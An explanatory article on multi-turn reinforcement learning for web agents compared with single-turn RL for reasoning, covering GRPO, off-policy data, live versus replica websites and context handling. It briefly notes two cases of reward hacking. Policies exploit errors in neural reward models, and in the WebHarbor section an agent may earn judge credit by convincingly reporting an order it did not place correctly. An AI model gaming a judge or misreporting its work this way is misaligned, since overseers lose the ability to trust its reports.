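# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language-model web agents, compared with single-turn reinforcement learning for reasoning

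## How answering a question differs from completing a task on a website

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts rather than giving it examples to copy. It has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, where a model writes one answer and a program scores it. Researchers now also apply it to web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. A web agent reads a page, clicks or types, reads the next page, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. It usually gets a single score at the end.

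In single-turn reinforcement learning (RL), the model gives one answer and is trained on the grade it receives. In multi-turn RL, something outside the model, called the environment, responds between the model's outputs. For a web agent, the environment is the browser and the websites it loads. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) described most existing studies as restricted to single-turn RL. Researchers disagree about whether single-turn methods need to be redesigned for the web or only need better supporting infrastructure.

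### Policy, reward and policy gradient

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In this sense, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities.

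A reward is a number that measures how good an attempt was. Training tries to raise the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is one complete attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the attempts the current policy might produce. The difficulty is that a marking program offers no slope to climb. It returns "right" or "wrong" and gives no hint of which parameter to turn. The policy gradient gets round this. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the result, which dates from the early 1990s:

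$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ (for text, the next token) and $s_t$ is the situation in which the policy chose it (for text, everything written so far). The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely. In practice, the algorithm samples some attempts, scores them, and makes every token of each attempt more likely in proportion to its score, without anyone needing to know why an attempt worked.

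In this raw form, the method is noisy. If scores run from 60 to 100, the update pushes strongly to make even a poor attempt more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's normal score, from each score. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every possible action cancels out. The baseline helps estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation.

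### One answer, one mark

The historical example of single-turn RL is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained it by applying reinforcement learning to a general language model without first showing it worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit the company doubled late in training. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker ran test cases. Answers also earned an equally weighted reward for keeping their reasoning inside designated tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

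The algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. The standard method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from a half-written answer and uses the prediction as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer gets a score. GRPO drops it and compares the answers with one another:

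$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

$G$ is the number of answers sampled for one question, which is 16 in R1-Zero. $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they spread around the average. $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update.

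GRPO then gives every token of answer $i$ the same value, $A_i$, whether the token belongs to a useful step or to filler. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far from what it was when the model wrote the answer, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

### A purchase, turn by turn

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes single-turn RL, the kind used for mathematics questions, as a decision process of length one, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response, and the episode ends. A web task has to be described as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that the model sees, such as the page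 now on the screen. The model chooses each action based on the observations and actions so far. A transition rule, which for a website is the site's own software, turns the old state and the action into a new state. The model receives a reward at the end.

A turn is one observation followed by one response from the model. An episode is a complete attempt, from the first observation to the stop action or the turn limit. An outcome reward is a single score, given at the end, for whether the model completed the task. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the simplest kind, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

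*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated store with 1.18 million products copied from amazon.com and four kinds of page: search, results, item and item detail. The model can type a query on the search page, but on every other page it can only press buttons. In one task, it is told to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The episode below is invented, but it uses only moves that the store allows.

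At turn 1 the model sees the search page and the instruction, and types a query for black and blue sneakers. At turn 2 it sees a list of results and opens the first shoe. The item page at turn 3 shows colours and a price of 75 dollars but nothing about rain, so the model opens the description. At turn 4 it reads that the shoe has a mesh upper, which would let water in, and goes back to the search page. It searches again at turn 5, this time with the word "waterproof". It picks another shoe from the new results at turn 6 and opens its description at turn 7, which lists a waterproof lining and a soft sole. The model returns to the item page at turn 8, selects the black-and-blue version at turn 9, and presses Buy at turn 10. The episode then ends, and the model receives its first reward.

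The store computes that reward from a list of product attributes that the model never sees. This instruction has four requirements: a waterproof shoe, a soft sole, the right colour and the right price. The reward is the share of these requirements that the purchase meets, scaled down if the product is the wrong type. The shoe in the example earns 1. If the model had skipped turn 9 and bought the wrong colour, it would have earned 0.75, which WebShop does not count as a success.

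The second query was probably the most important action, and the model had no reason to make it until it had read about the mesh upper. The task was partially observed in that the store's database contained this fact from the start, but the model had to click twice to learn it.

WebShop is easier to use than the live web. Its search engine is deterministic, so the same query always returns the same list, and its buttons always work. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on live websites in *OpenWebRL* and had to deal with pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and actions that failed without any visible sign. In their system, one turn can contain several actions, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter.

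### Cases that look alike

A chain of reasoning is a single turn, however long it gets, because the model receives no new information from outside while writing it. Each token is added to the end of the text, and the next token depends only on the problem, the text so far and the model's parameters. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution, write "wait", and go back over an earlier step. This can resemble a multi-turn episode, but nothing outside the model prompted the correction.

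Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem are not turns either. The 16 answers in a GRPO group are separate one-turn episodes, each starting from the same clean prompt with no access to the others. Attempts become turns if software reports a failure to the model and lets it continue in the same context, as can happen when a model solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. In ToRL, a system described in Wolfe's overview *Agentic RL*, the model writes a piece of code, generation pauses, a sandbox runs the code, and the output or error message is added to the text before the model continues. This is strictly multi-turn because the sandbox returns a result to the model, but the interaction is limited. Most of the ToRL experiments allowed one call per problem, and the problem stayed the same whatever the code did.

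*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents to answer factual questions by writing search queries in the middle of their reasoning. Each query retrieves passages of text, and the model may then search again or give its answer. Training used standard PPO or GRPO, except that the update skips the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. The reward was an exact match with the correct answer. On seven question-answering datasets, the larger model scored 41% higher, in relative terms, than systems that retrieve text without this training, and the smaller model scored 20% higher. Jin and colleagues regard their method as an extension of R1-Zero. This is reasonable because a query to this kind of search engine changes the information available to the model but not the collection being searched, so a bad query only wastes some time.

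Browser agents can change a website's state by filling carts, sending forms, deleting posts and placing orders. Zhang and colleagues distinguish actions that acquire information from actions that modify the environment. This distinction applies to individual actions rather than whole products, so a browser agent that looks up a museum's opening hours is still searching, though in more steps. WebShop is closer to search than its shopping theme suggests, because every action before clicking Buy only moves the model between pages or sets an option that it can change later. Results from WebShop are therefore good evidence about acting in sequence with a partial view, but weaker evidence about actions that the model cannot undo.

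### Thirty thousand tokens or ten turns

Web tasks are often longer than reasoning problems, but not always, so length alone does not explain why they are harder to learn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit, puts hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens in a single turn, and tasks like those in WebShop at 5,000 to 30,000 tokens over 5 to 20 turns. A ten-turn purchase may well be shorter than a 30,000-token proof. If horizon meant the number of choices the policy makes, the proof would have a much longer horizon, since every token is a choice.

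The purchase differs from the proof in where the model gets its information and how mistakes affect later steps. Everything the proof depends on is in the problem or the model before the first token. If the model writes a false lemma at token 8,000, it can reject the lemma at token 20,000, and the mistake only makes the response longer. In the purchase, the model could not have learned about the mesh upper by thinking longer at turn 1. A wrong click also changes what the model sees next, so a mistake at turn 2 affects the information available for every later decision.

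It is also easier to restart a proof partway through than a task on a live website. To find out whether the proof went wrong at token 15,000, a researcher can feed the first 15,000 tokens back into the model and sample a few hundred new continuations. Zhang cautions that this does not restore the exact internal state of the original run, but training methods for reasoning make good use of it. Doing the same for turn 5 of a purchase requires restoring the shop to its state at turn 5, which is easy enough in a simulator but usually impossible on somebody else's website.

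How much harder these differences make learning depends on more than the number of turns. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning, but later denies that the horizon alone implies any universal multiplier. The later claim is safer, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions within an episode relate to one another.

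### Five assumptions, and the case against worrying about them

Single-turn RL on mathematics relies on conditions that are easy to miss because mathematics problems meet them automatically. The argument that web agents need different methods is based on five of these conditions.

1. Problems are fixed and cheap to retry. R1-Zero produced 512 answers for every update, and a question was the same question on the sixteenth attempt as on the first. An agent that changes things needs a separate copy of its environment for each attempt, or one attempt will spoil the next. That can be a real burden: Wolfe quotes a team training coding agents whose 512 parallel containers crashed the software that managed them.

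2. Everything needed is in view. A competition problem fits in its prompt, while a shop shows one page at a time.

3. One score can be shared across the whole response. GRPO already does this crudely in mathematics, where a correct proof earns credit for its detours too. Multi-turn GRPO applies the same rule to whole episodes, so in the shopping example the visit to the mesh shoe and the query that led to the right one would get identical credit.

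4. The starting model sometimes succeeds. At R1-Zero's initial AIME accuracy, a group of 16 answers would contain two or three right ones on average. A model that never gets as far as the Buy button produces 16 zeros, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

5. Success can be checked exactly. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as markers for reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, the policy learns to exploit their errors. WebShop can calculate its reward because its builders hold the product database. Live websites come with no answer key, and Yang and colleagues used another model as the judge.

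The opposing view is that these are engineering matters that leave the algorithm unchanged, and the mathematics supports it. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they disappear when we differentiate with respect to $\theta$, as Shen and colleagues show step by step. This leaves the formula given earlier, now summed over everything the model wrote in the episode. The policy gradient is therefore correct even if the website is random, partly hidden and completely unknown to the trainer. Wolfe makes a similar argument from practice, saying that the mechanics of training are much the same for agents and ordinary language models, and that the main difference is in collecting the attempts.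 Search-R1 is consistent with this view, and Wei and colleagues call their web system a "minimalist approach".

The derivation applies only to an average over unlimited attempts. It does not show how many attempts a usable estimate takes, or what happens when every reward is zero or the judge is wrong. Evidence from practice is also inconclusive. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2, a recent language model, switched from GRPO to PPO for long tasks. Their software splits very long episodes into pieces, so different attempts at one task produced different numbers of pieces to train on, which made comparison within a group awkward. Long episodes therefore forced a change of algorithm, which counts against the view that only the engineering differs. However, PPO is older than GRPO and was already used for single-turn training.

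## Learning from websites that respond and change

Single-turn RL assumes that problems stay fixed and are easy to retry. Websites, however, can change when the agent clicks on them or when their owners update them, and every attempt occupies a browser that has to wait for pages to load. Someone training a web agent therefore has to choose whether to reuse old attempts or collect new ones, and whether to collect them on real websites or on copies.

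### Logging out, then editing a profile

WebAgent-R1 (Wei et al.) illustrates the problem with an agent that must log out of an account and then edit that account's profile. After logging out, the agent cannot open the profile page until it logs in again.

An agent can undo a log-out if it can log back in, but it cannot take back a sent message or, on many sites, restore a deleted post. Pressing the browser's Back button does not cancel an order either. These changes remain after the agent's attempt at the task ends.

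This undermines GRPO's central comparison, which makes sense only if all the attempts in a group start from the same situation. Suppose eight attempts share one account and the task is to delete the newest comment. The first attempt deletes it, the second deletes the comment that is now at the top, and so on, so rewards come to depend on the order in which the attempts ran. Wei and colleagues start each attempt on the same page in its own browser with its own cookies, the small files that record, among other things, whether a user is logged in. One attempt can then log out without affecting the others. However, separate cookies do not isolate what a site stores on its server, so a post deleted in one browser is gone for all of them until someone resets the site.

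The example also shows how training data can become outdated. Suppose the data come from an earlier version of the agent that never logged out, so the user is already logged in whenever the profile page opens. A newer version that does log out will face a login page that is not in its training data, and it may keep trying to edit a profile it cannot reach. Wei and colleagues conclude that an agent should learn from its own current behaviour. Their example is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often old data could mislead an agent in this way.

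### What an old episode is worth

Training is on-policy if the episodes come from the current version of the model, and off-policy if they come from older versions or other models. Off-policy methods often keep past episodes in a store called a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, instead of discarding them after a single update. This saves time because a web episode can run for dozens of turns, and each turn requires waiting for the model and then for the website.

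In principle, a trainer can correct for an episode's age by giving it a weight:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

$T$ is the number of turns, $a_t$ is the model's response at turn $t$, and $h_t$ is everything the model had seen and done by then. The weight compares how likely the new and old versions are to produce these responses. The website's probabilities cancel, as they did in the policy gradient, provided the website still behaves as it did when the agent visited it. With these weights, old episodes give the right answer on average, as long as the old version had some chance of producing any response the new one might.

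Long episodes make the correction very noisy, because an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios for each response. An episode of ten responses has a weight of about 6.2 if the new version is 20% more likely to give each one, and about 0.11 if it is 20% less likely, so the first episode counts almost 60 times as much as the second. Over 30 turns, the same differences produce weights of about 237 and 0.001, and a few episodes determine nearly all of the update.

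PPO and GRPO avoid the product by computing a ratio for each token separately and clipping it. This keeps updates stable, but it adjusts only for how likely the model was to give a response on a certain page, not for how likely it was to reach that page. The omission matters little for a batch collected a few minutes ago but could matter a lot for one collected many versions ago. In the log-out example, no weighting would help, because the old episodes contain no login page to weight.

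On live websites, the pages in an old episode may also no longer exist. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper about building replicas of real websites, reports that site changes had made 22% of tasks out of date in WebVoyager, a 2024 test set that covers 15 popular live websites. An episode stored when those tasks still worked would train the agent on pages it will never see again, and the ratio of policy probabilities does not account for this change.

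### Fresh episodes on five self-hosted websites

Wei and colleagues tested fresh data on WebArena-Lite, a human-checked selection of tasks from WebArena. The tasks use five websites that researchers can run on their own machines: a forum, a code-sharing site, a map, an online shop and the shop's content management system. Simple rules check the final state of the site, for instance by looking for a confirmation message. The researchers used 165 tasks for testing and the remaining 647 for training. Training and testing used the same five websites, so the scores measure how well an agent handles new tasks on familiar sites, not on unfamiliar ones.

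Two models first received supervised training on 9,460 example episodes, known as a warm start, and then learned from fresh episodes through multi-turn GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B completed 6.1% of test tasks before this training, 20.0% after the warm start and 33.9% after RL. Llama-3.1-8B completed 8.5%, 20.6% and 44.8% at the same stages. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model that had no training on these sites, completed 39.4%.

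Wei and colleagues also compared their method with three others on Llama-3.1-8B. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates stored episodes but gives more weight to actions that turned out well. DigiRL, designed for agents that operate devices, collects new attempts and reuses old ones. WebRL does this too, but it also adds new training tasks written by GPT-4 and uses a separate model to judge whether the agent completed them.

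| Method | Training episodes | Success on 165 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | Fixed examples | 20.6% |
| AWR | Stored episodes | 28.5% |
| DigiRL | New attempts and a replay buffer | 30.3% |
| WebRL | New attempts, a replay buffer and generated tasks | 42.4% |
| WebAgent-R1 | New attempts by the current version only | 44.8% |

The gap between WebAgent-R1 and WebRL is too small to read the table as a ranking by freshness of data. WebAgent-R1 completed 74 of the 165 tasks and WebRL completed 70. The 95% margin of error on either score is between seven and eight points, so another sample of tasks could easily reverse the order. WebRL scored higher on the forum (63.2% to 47.4%) and the map (36.7% to 23.1%), and lower on the other three sites.

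Even a wider gap would not identify the cause, because the methods differ in their update rules, rewards and training tasks as well as in the age of their data. DigiRL and WebRL both reuse old episodes, yet in the table they are 12 points apart, five times the gap between WebRL and WebAgent-R1. Something other than the age of the data clearly matters a great deal. An experiment to isolate the effect of age would have to vary only the age of the episodes and keep the model, tasks, reward and algorithm the same.

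The comparison does support a simpler approach. WebAgent-R1 did at least as well as a system with a replay buffer, generated tasks and a trained judge, though it had none of these. It needed no judge because WebArena's own rules supplied the reward, which they can't do on other people's websites.

### Moving to the live web

Yang and colleagues used live websites to train OpenWebRL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. The warm start used only 412 successful episodes from a much larger model, and RL then used about 2,200 tasks. The agent produced about 54,000 episodes across training, and the main run took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

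The researchers tested the agent on WebVoyager, on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks across 136 websites, and on DeepShop, whose shopping tasks each have several requirements.

| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After warm start | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After RL | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

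RL added an average of 16.4 points, more than the 12.7 from the warm start, although the two gains were almost equal on DeepShop. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from an average of 48.0% to 68.7%, barely ahead of the smaller model. These gains are good evidence that multi-turn GRPO can work on real websites with a judge model in place of an answer key.

They also depended on a lot of work to make the web behave more like a fixed problem. Before training, the researchers removed tasks from obscure or unstable websites. Each episode ran in its own sandbox, so a crash or a leftover cookie could not affect other episodes. The software retried pages that failed to load, recorded why each episode ended, and could blacklist sites it repeatedly failed to reach. For the official test scores, the team used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

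Recording the cause of a failure matters because GRPO can penalise actions that did not cause it. If four attempts take exactly the same sensible actions, but three succeed and a CAPTCHA stops the fourth, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the blocked one gets about −1.73. The update then discourages the blocked attempt three times as strongly as it encourages each of the others, though the agent did nothing different. If blocking is random, these errors cancel over many episodes and only add noise. If a site tends to block agents that search quickly, the agent learns to search slowly, which its developers may or may not want. Yang and colleagues discarded any group whose attempts all earned the same reward, which removes the cases where a site blocked every attempt.

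Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the trained agent's failed episodes and attributed 51% to problems with access or the environment. Another 27% came from faulty reasoning or losing track of the task's requirements, 13% from misreading the page or acting on the wrong part of it, and 9% from unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge. About half of the failures are therefore weak evidence of the policy's quality, and more RL of the same kind will not get the agent into a site that blocks automated visitors. The replica builders had similar trouble in tests on the live web, where *WebHarbor* reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

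### One, two or three updates from the same batch

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the value of fresh data. They kept the method the same and varied how many updates the model made on each batch of episodes before collecting a new one. With one update per batch, the data are as fresh as possible, but by the second and third updates the model already differs from the version that produced the episodes.

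Learning was slowest with one update. Two updates gave the best results on both the training reward and the test tasks. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the test score peaked early and then fell.

With the same number of episodes in each setting, a little reuse therefore worked better than training only on the freshest data. Holding episodes equal is the right way to compare the settings when collecting episodes takes most of the resources. This result does not contradict Wei and colleagues' warning, since learning twice from a batch that is minutes old is very different from learning from a buffer that spans the agent's whole history.

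Yang and colleagues attribute the decline at three updates to too much reuse, which makes the data more off-policy and can lead to over-optimization. Over-optimization fits the curves better. If stale data were simply producing bad updates, the training reward should be lower too. A high training reward with a falling test score looks more like overfitting to the 2,200 training tasks or to the judge's preferences. Reusing a batch encourages this even if the episodes are recent.

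### Training without waiting for the slowest browser

Running browsers in parallel speeds up collection, but episodes finish at different times. An agent may buy the right shoe in six turns in one browser and spend thirty turns on a slow site in another. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, expensive GPUs sit idle until the last browser is done. WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL collect episodes asynchronously, meaning that each browser proceeds without waiting for the others.

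Asynchronous training goes further by letting data collection and learning overlap. Usually, the browsers keep working while the trainer updates the model, and they switch to the new parameters when these are ready. An episode may therefore reach the trainer after the model has changed, or begin under one version of the model and end under another. This saves time but means training on slightly old data, so even a team that never keeps a replay buffer can hardly avoid the question of data reuse.

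MolmoWeb 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 2 December 2026, is trained this way. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, describes a family of visual web agents in three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, whose weights and training data the institute is releasing. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), describes two rounds of supervised training followed by RL on the live web with 20,000 tasks, about nine times as many as OpenWebRL used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged whether each attempt had succeeded. According to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the announcement, the judge needed only one call per attempt, and the asynchronous set-up made each training step about three times faster. If older episodes make each step less useful, the model needs more steps, and training as a whole speeds up by less than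 that.

Le Fil IA credits RL on real sites for the improvement in the agents' scores. On Online-Mind2Web, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% and the 4-billion-parameter model 60.3%. Yang and colleagues list a score of 31.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version of the first MolmoWeb, which learned only by imitating examples. The institute's small agents thus nearly doubled their score within a year. Not all of that gain can be attributed to RL, because the two releases may not share a starting model or supervised data, and a newer judge scored the second one.

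There is also some doubt about the scores. According to the forum post, an appendix to the technical report gives the largest model 63.0% on Online-Mind2Web, not 75.3%, and 34.5%, not 46.0%, on Odysseys, a set of complex browsing tasks that counts only perfect completion. The appendix gives a 95% confidence interval of 57.3% to 68.3% for the lower Online-Mind2Web score, so luck in the choice of tasks does not explain the difference. The post suggests that the test settings may have differed. MolmoWeb 2 beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 44.5% on Odysseys, only if the higher scores are used. The discrepancy also matters for judging training methods, because a 12-point difference between two scores for one model is almost as large as the 13.9 points that OpenWebRL gained from RL on WebVoyager.

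### Live search against a stored copy

If the live web is slow, costly and unreliable, developers might prefer to train an agent on a copy. The usual worry is that skills learned in simulation work less well in the real setting, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Ai2 tested for this gap with DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter research agent that answers questions by searching for documents, reading them and searching again.

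Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that one attempt at a research question often takes more than 100 searches, and that a training run can produce about 10 million. Search fees alone came to around $5,000 per run for the agent's predecessor. The search provider also limits how many queries a customer can send per second, so past a certain point, adding GPUs does not speed up training because the extra attempts have to wait to search.

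In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced live search with a local collection of documents. They began with an existing collection and a small set of seeds, such as names or users' questions. A research agent explored the collection from each seed, then wrote a training question and a way to check the answer. The software then simulated the queries an agent would probably type while answering the question, fetched matching pages from the web once, and stored them. During training, the agent searched only this store.

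The researchers built three such environments, for general web search, finance and science, and compared training in them with training on live search. Simulation cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time each attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8. The researchers then tested all the agents on the live web. The untrained model scored 27.5%, the one trained on live search 35.4%, and the one trained in simulation 38.2%. The fees exclude the cost of the computing needed to build the environments, but a team can reuse an environment for many runs.

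Chen and colleagues claim only that they saw no sim-to-real gap, which is a sensible reading of a 2.8-point lead. Earlier work had found a gap for agents trained with local search, so a local copy is not automatically good enough. The contents of the collection seem to matter, since the same training questions produced better agents when the collection included pages fetched for likely queries than when it was a fixed one such as Wikipedia. Training with a weaker search engine made the task harder but led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web, so a simulator can apparently be useful without being faithful in every respect.

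All of this concerns search, where a query doesn't change the collection, so the simulator only has to return reasonable documents. A simulated shop, by contrast, has to remember an order, show it in the customer's account, reduce the stock and refuse to cancel the same order twice. If the simulator leaves out a consequence, the agent learns something false about how the website works. For example, if a replica let users edit a profile after logging out, an agent trained on it would learn that it never needs to log in.

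### Replicas that store what the agent did

*WebHarbor* tries to provide those consequences with replicas of websites. Over about five months, 57 volunteers and their coding agents recreated 153 sites and wrote 3,518 tasks for them. About 36% of the tasks change data that the site stores, and 32% require the agent to log in. Human checking was essential because the coding agents often overlooked broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. In a pilot with 26 sites, 14 had such faults. A finished replica takes about seven seconds to return to its starting state, so a task becomes nearly as fixed and as quick to retry as a mathematics problem.

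To test the replicas for training, the team took OpenWebRL's warm-started model and applied the same RL objective and the same kind of reward, but in the replicas instead of on live websites. The resulting agent averaged 75.8% on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, against 70.6% for OpenWebRL-4B. This may be a second case of simulation beating the live web, although the scores are not strictly comparable. The new agent's score excludes trials spoiled by obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, while the official OpenWebRL-4B score, published by Yang and colleagues, includes them.

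Websites that store changes provide a better test. The team used 226 tasks from WebArena, whose sites were not used in either agent's RL training, and 306 held-out tasks from its own replicas. Scripts checked the results for both sets of tasks.

| 4-billion-parameter agent | WebArena | Held-out replica tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After warm start | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| After RL on live websites | 20.4% | 19.7% |
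| After RL in replicas | 28.8% | 30.0% |

The middle row is the most surprising. RL raised OpenWebRL-4B's average on live benchmarks by 16.4 points, but made it worse than it was before RL on sites where actions change state. A good score on the live web therefore does not imply competence at tasks that change state. The drop is likely because the model's live tasks mostly rewarded finding information, since tasks behind a login are hard to include in live training.

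Training in replicas avoided this loss but added little beyond the warm start. The agent gained six tasks out of 226 on WebArena and about three out of 306 on the replica tasks, and either gain could be due to chance. When an AI agent judged the replica tasks instead of the scripts, the gain looked larger, from 35.5% to 41.5%. The reward may partly explain this. A language model judged the agent's final answer without inspecting the site's database, so the agent could earn credit for convincingly reporting an order it had not placed correctly.

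The clearest improvement came when the team switched off WebArena's automatic login and gave the agent a username and password in the task description. The replica-trained agent completed 26.1% of these tasks, compared with 21.2% for the warm-started model and 16.8% for OpenWebRL-4B. Training on the replicas had given it many chances to practise logging in, which Wei and colleagues' imaginary agent never had.

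These results do not show that DR Tulu 2's finding holds for sites that change. The two agents trained on different tasks as well as in different environments, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the replicas rather than the tasks. The team also trained only one small model. A direct comparison would need the same state-changing tasks on a live site and its replica, which would mean placing and cancelling thousands of real orders on the live site.

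## What the model sees and remembers during an episode

A model solving a mathematics problem can see everything it has written so far. A web agent's software usually deletes old pages from the prompt to save space, so developers have to decide what the model sees at each turn. Their decision affects how well the agent acts and how the trainer must prepare its data.

### What a screenshot leaves out

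Under partial observation, some of what a web agent cannot see is further down the page or in a closed menu, and some is on the server, such as whether an order went through. The current page also omits what the model has already done. In the sneaker purchase, the second shoe's item page looked the same before and after the model read its description. The right action was to open the description the first time and to choose a colour the second time. A policy that looked only at the current page could not reliably do both. It needs the history,

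$$h_t = (q, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

where $q$ is the task, $o_t$ is the observation at turn $t$, and $a_t$ is the model's response.

A screenshot sometimes does not show whether the last action worked. Yang and colleagues mention clicks that may not have selected a text box, and scrolls that move nothing because the page is already at the bottom. An agent that cannot tell whether a click failed may repeat it turn after turn.

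### Why the agent cannot keep everything

Web pages are long, which limits the obvious remedy of keeping them all in the prompt. Wei and colleagues found that the HTML of one page often takes thousands of tokens, and their model could read only 16,384 tokens at once. At 3,000 tokens a page, the sixth page would not fit. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the growth for an agent that reads pages as text. The prompt reached about 90,000 tokens by turn 30, even though it included only the part of each page visible in the browser window. With screenshots, a 30-turn episode that keeps all of them can exceed a 64,000-token context.

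R1-Zero's answers ran to tens of thousands of tokens too, but the model wrote all of them. Most of the text in an agent's history comes from outside the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* that search results and pages made up more than 85% of the tokens in their agents' contexts.

Some developers give the agent a longer context. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with search and image tools, using a context of 128,000 tokens and up to 75 turns. When they started with these limits, the reward rose very slowly because a weak policy filled the long episodes with useless actions, so they had to raise the turn limit in stages.

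### Placeholders and running commentary

WebAgent-R1 keeps all of the model's earlier actions in the prompt, but only the current page. At turn 1, the prompt contains the task and the full HTML of the first page. At turn 2, the software replaces that page with the placeholder "Simplified html", keeps the model's first action, and adds the second page in full. By turn 10, the prompt contains nine placeholders, nine actions and one full page.

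In the sneaker purchase, this scheme would delete the description of the mesh upper as soon as the model left that page. The remaining history would show that the model had opened a description and gone back, but not why. Wei and colleagues' instructions let the model record useful information on a line beginning "# Note", so a fact stays available if the model identifies it as useful and notes it before the page is deleted.

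Placeholders are now so common that *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) uses them for old web pages even in the set-up it calls "full context". They can help or hurt results. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept only the five latest observations and replaced the rest with placeholders, one mid-strength model's accuracy on a set of hard search questions rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, although it made about 54 more tool calls per question. A stronger model's score on a different test fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Their agents could reopen any old page and had up to 500 turns. A browser agent with a 30-turn limit has far fewer chances to reopen pages.

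OpenWebRL keeps more text. At each turn, the model sees the task, the latest screenshot, all of its earlier responses, including the reasoning, and a short message about the result of each past action. To produce these messages, the software compares the address, open tabs, scroll position and selected element before and after each action. A message might describe a click that opened a new page, a scroll that changed nothing, or a text box that now contains something other than what the agent typed. The messages are especially useful when a turn contains several actions, because the final screenshot may not show which of them failed.

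The messages describe what happens in the browser, not in the website's database. After a click, for instance, the software checks for a new address or a new tab. If a button adds an item to the basket without causing either, the message reports only that the click happened and that no navigation followed.

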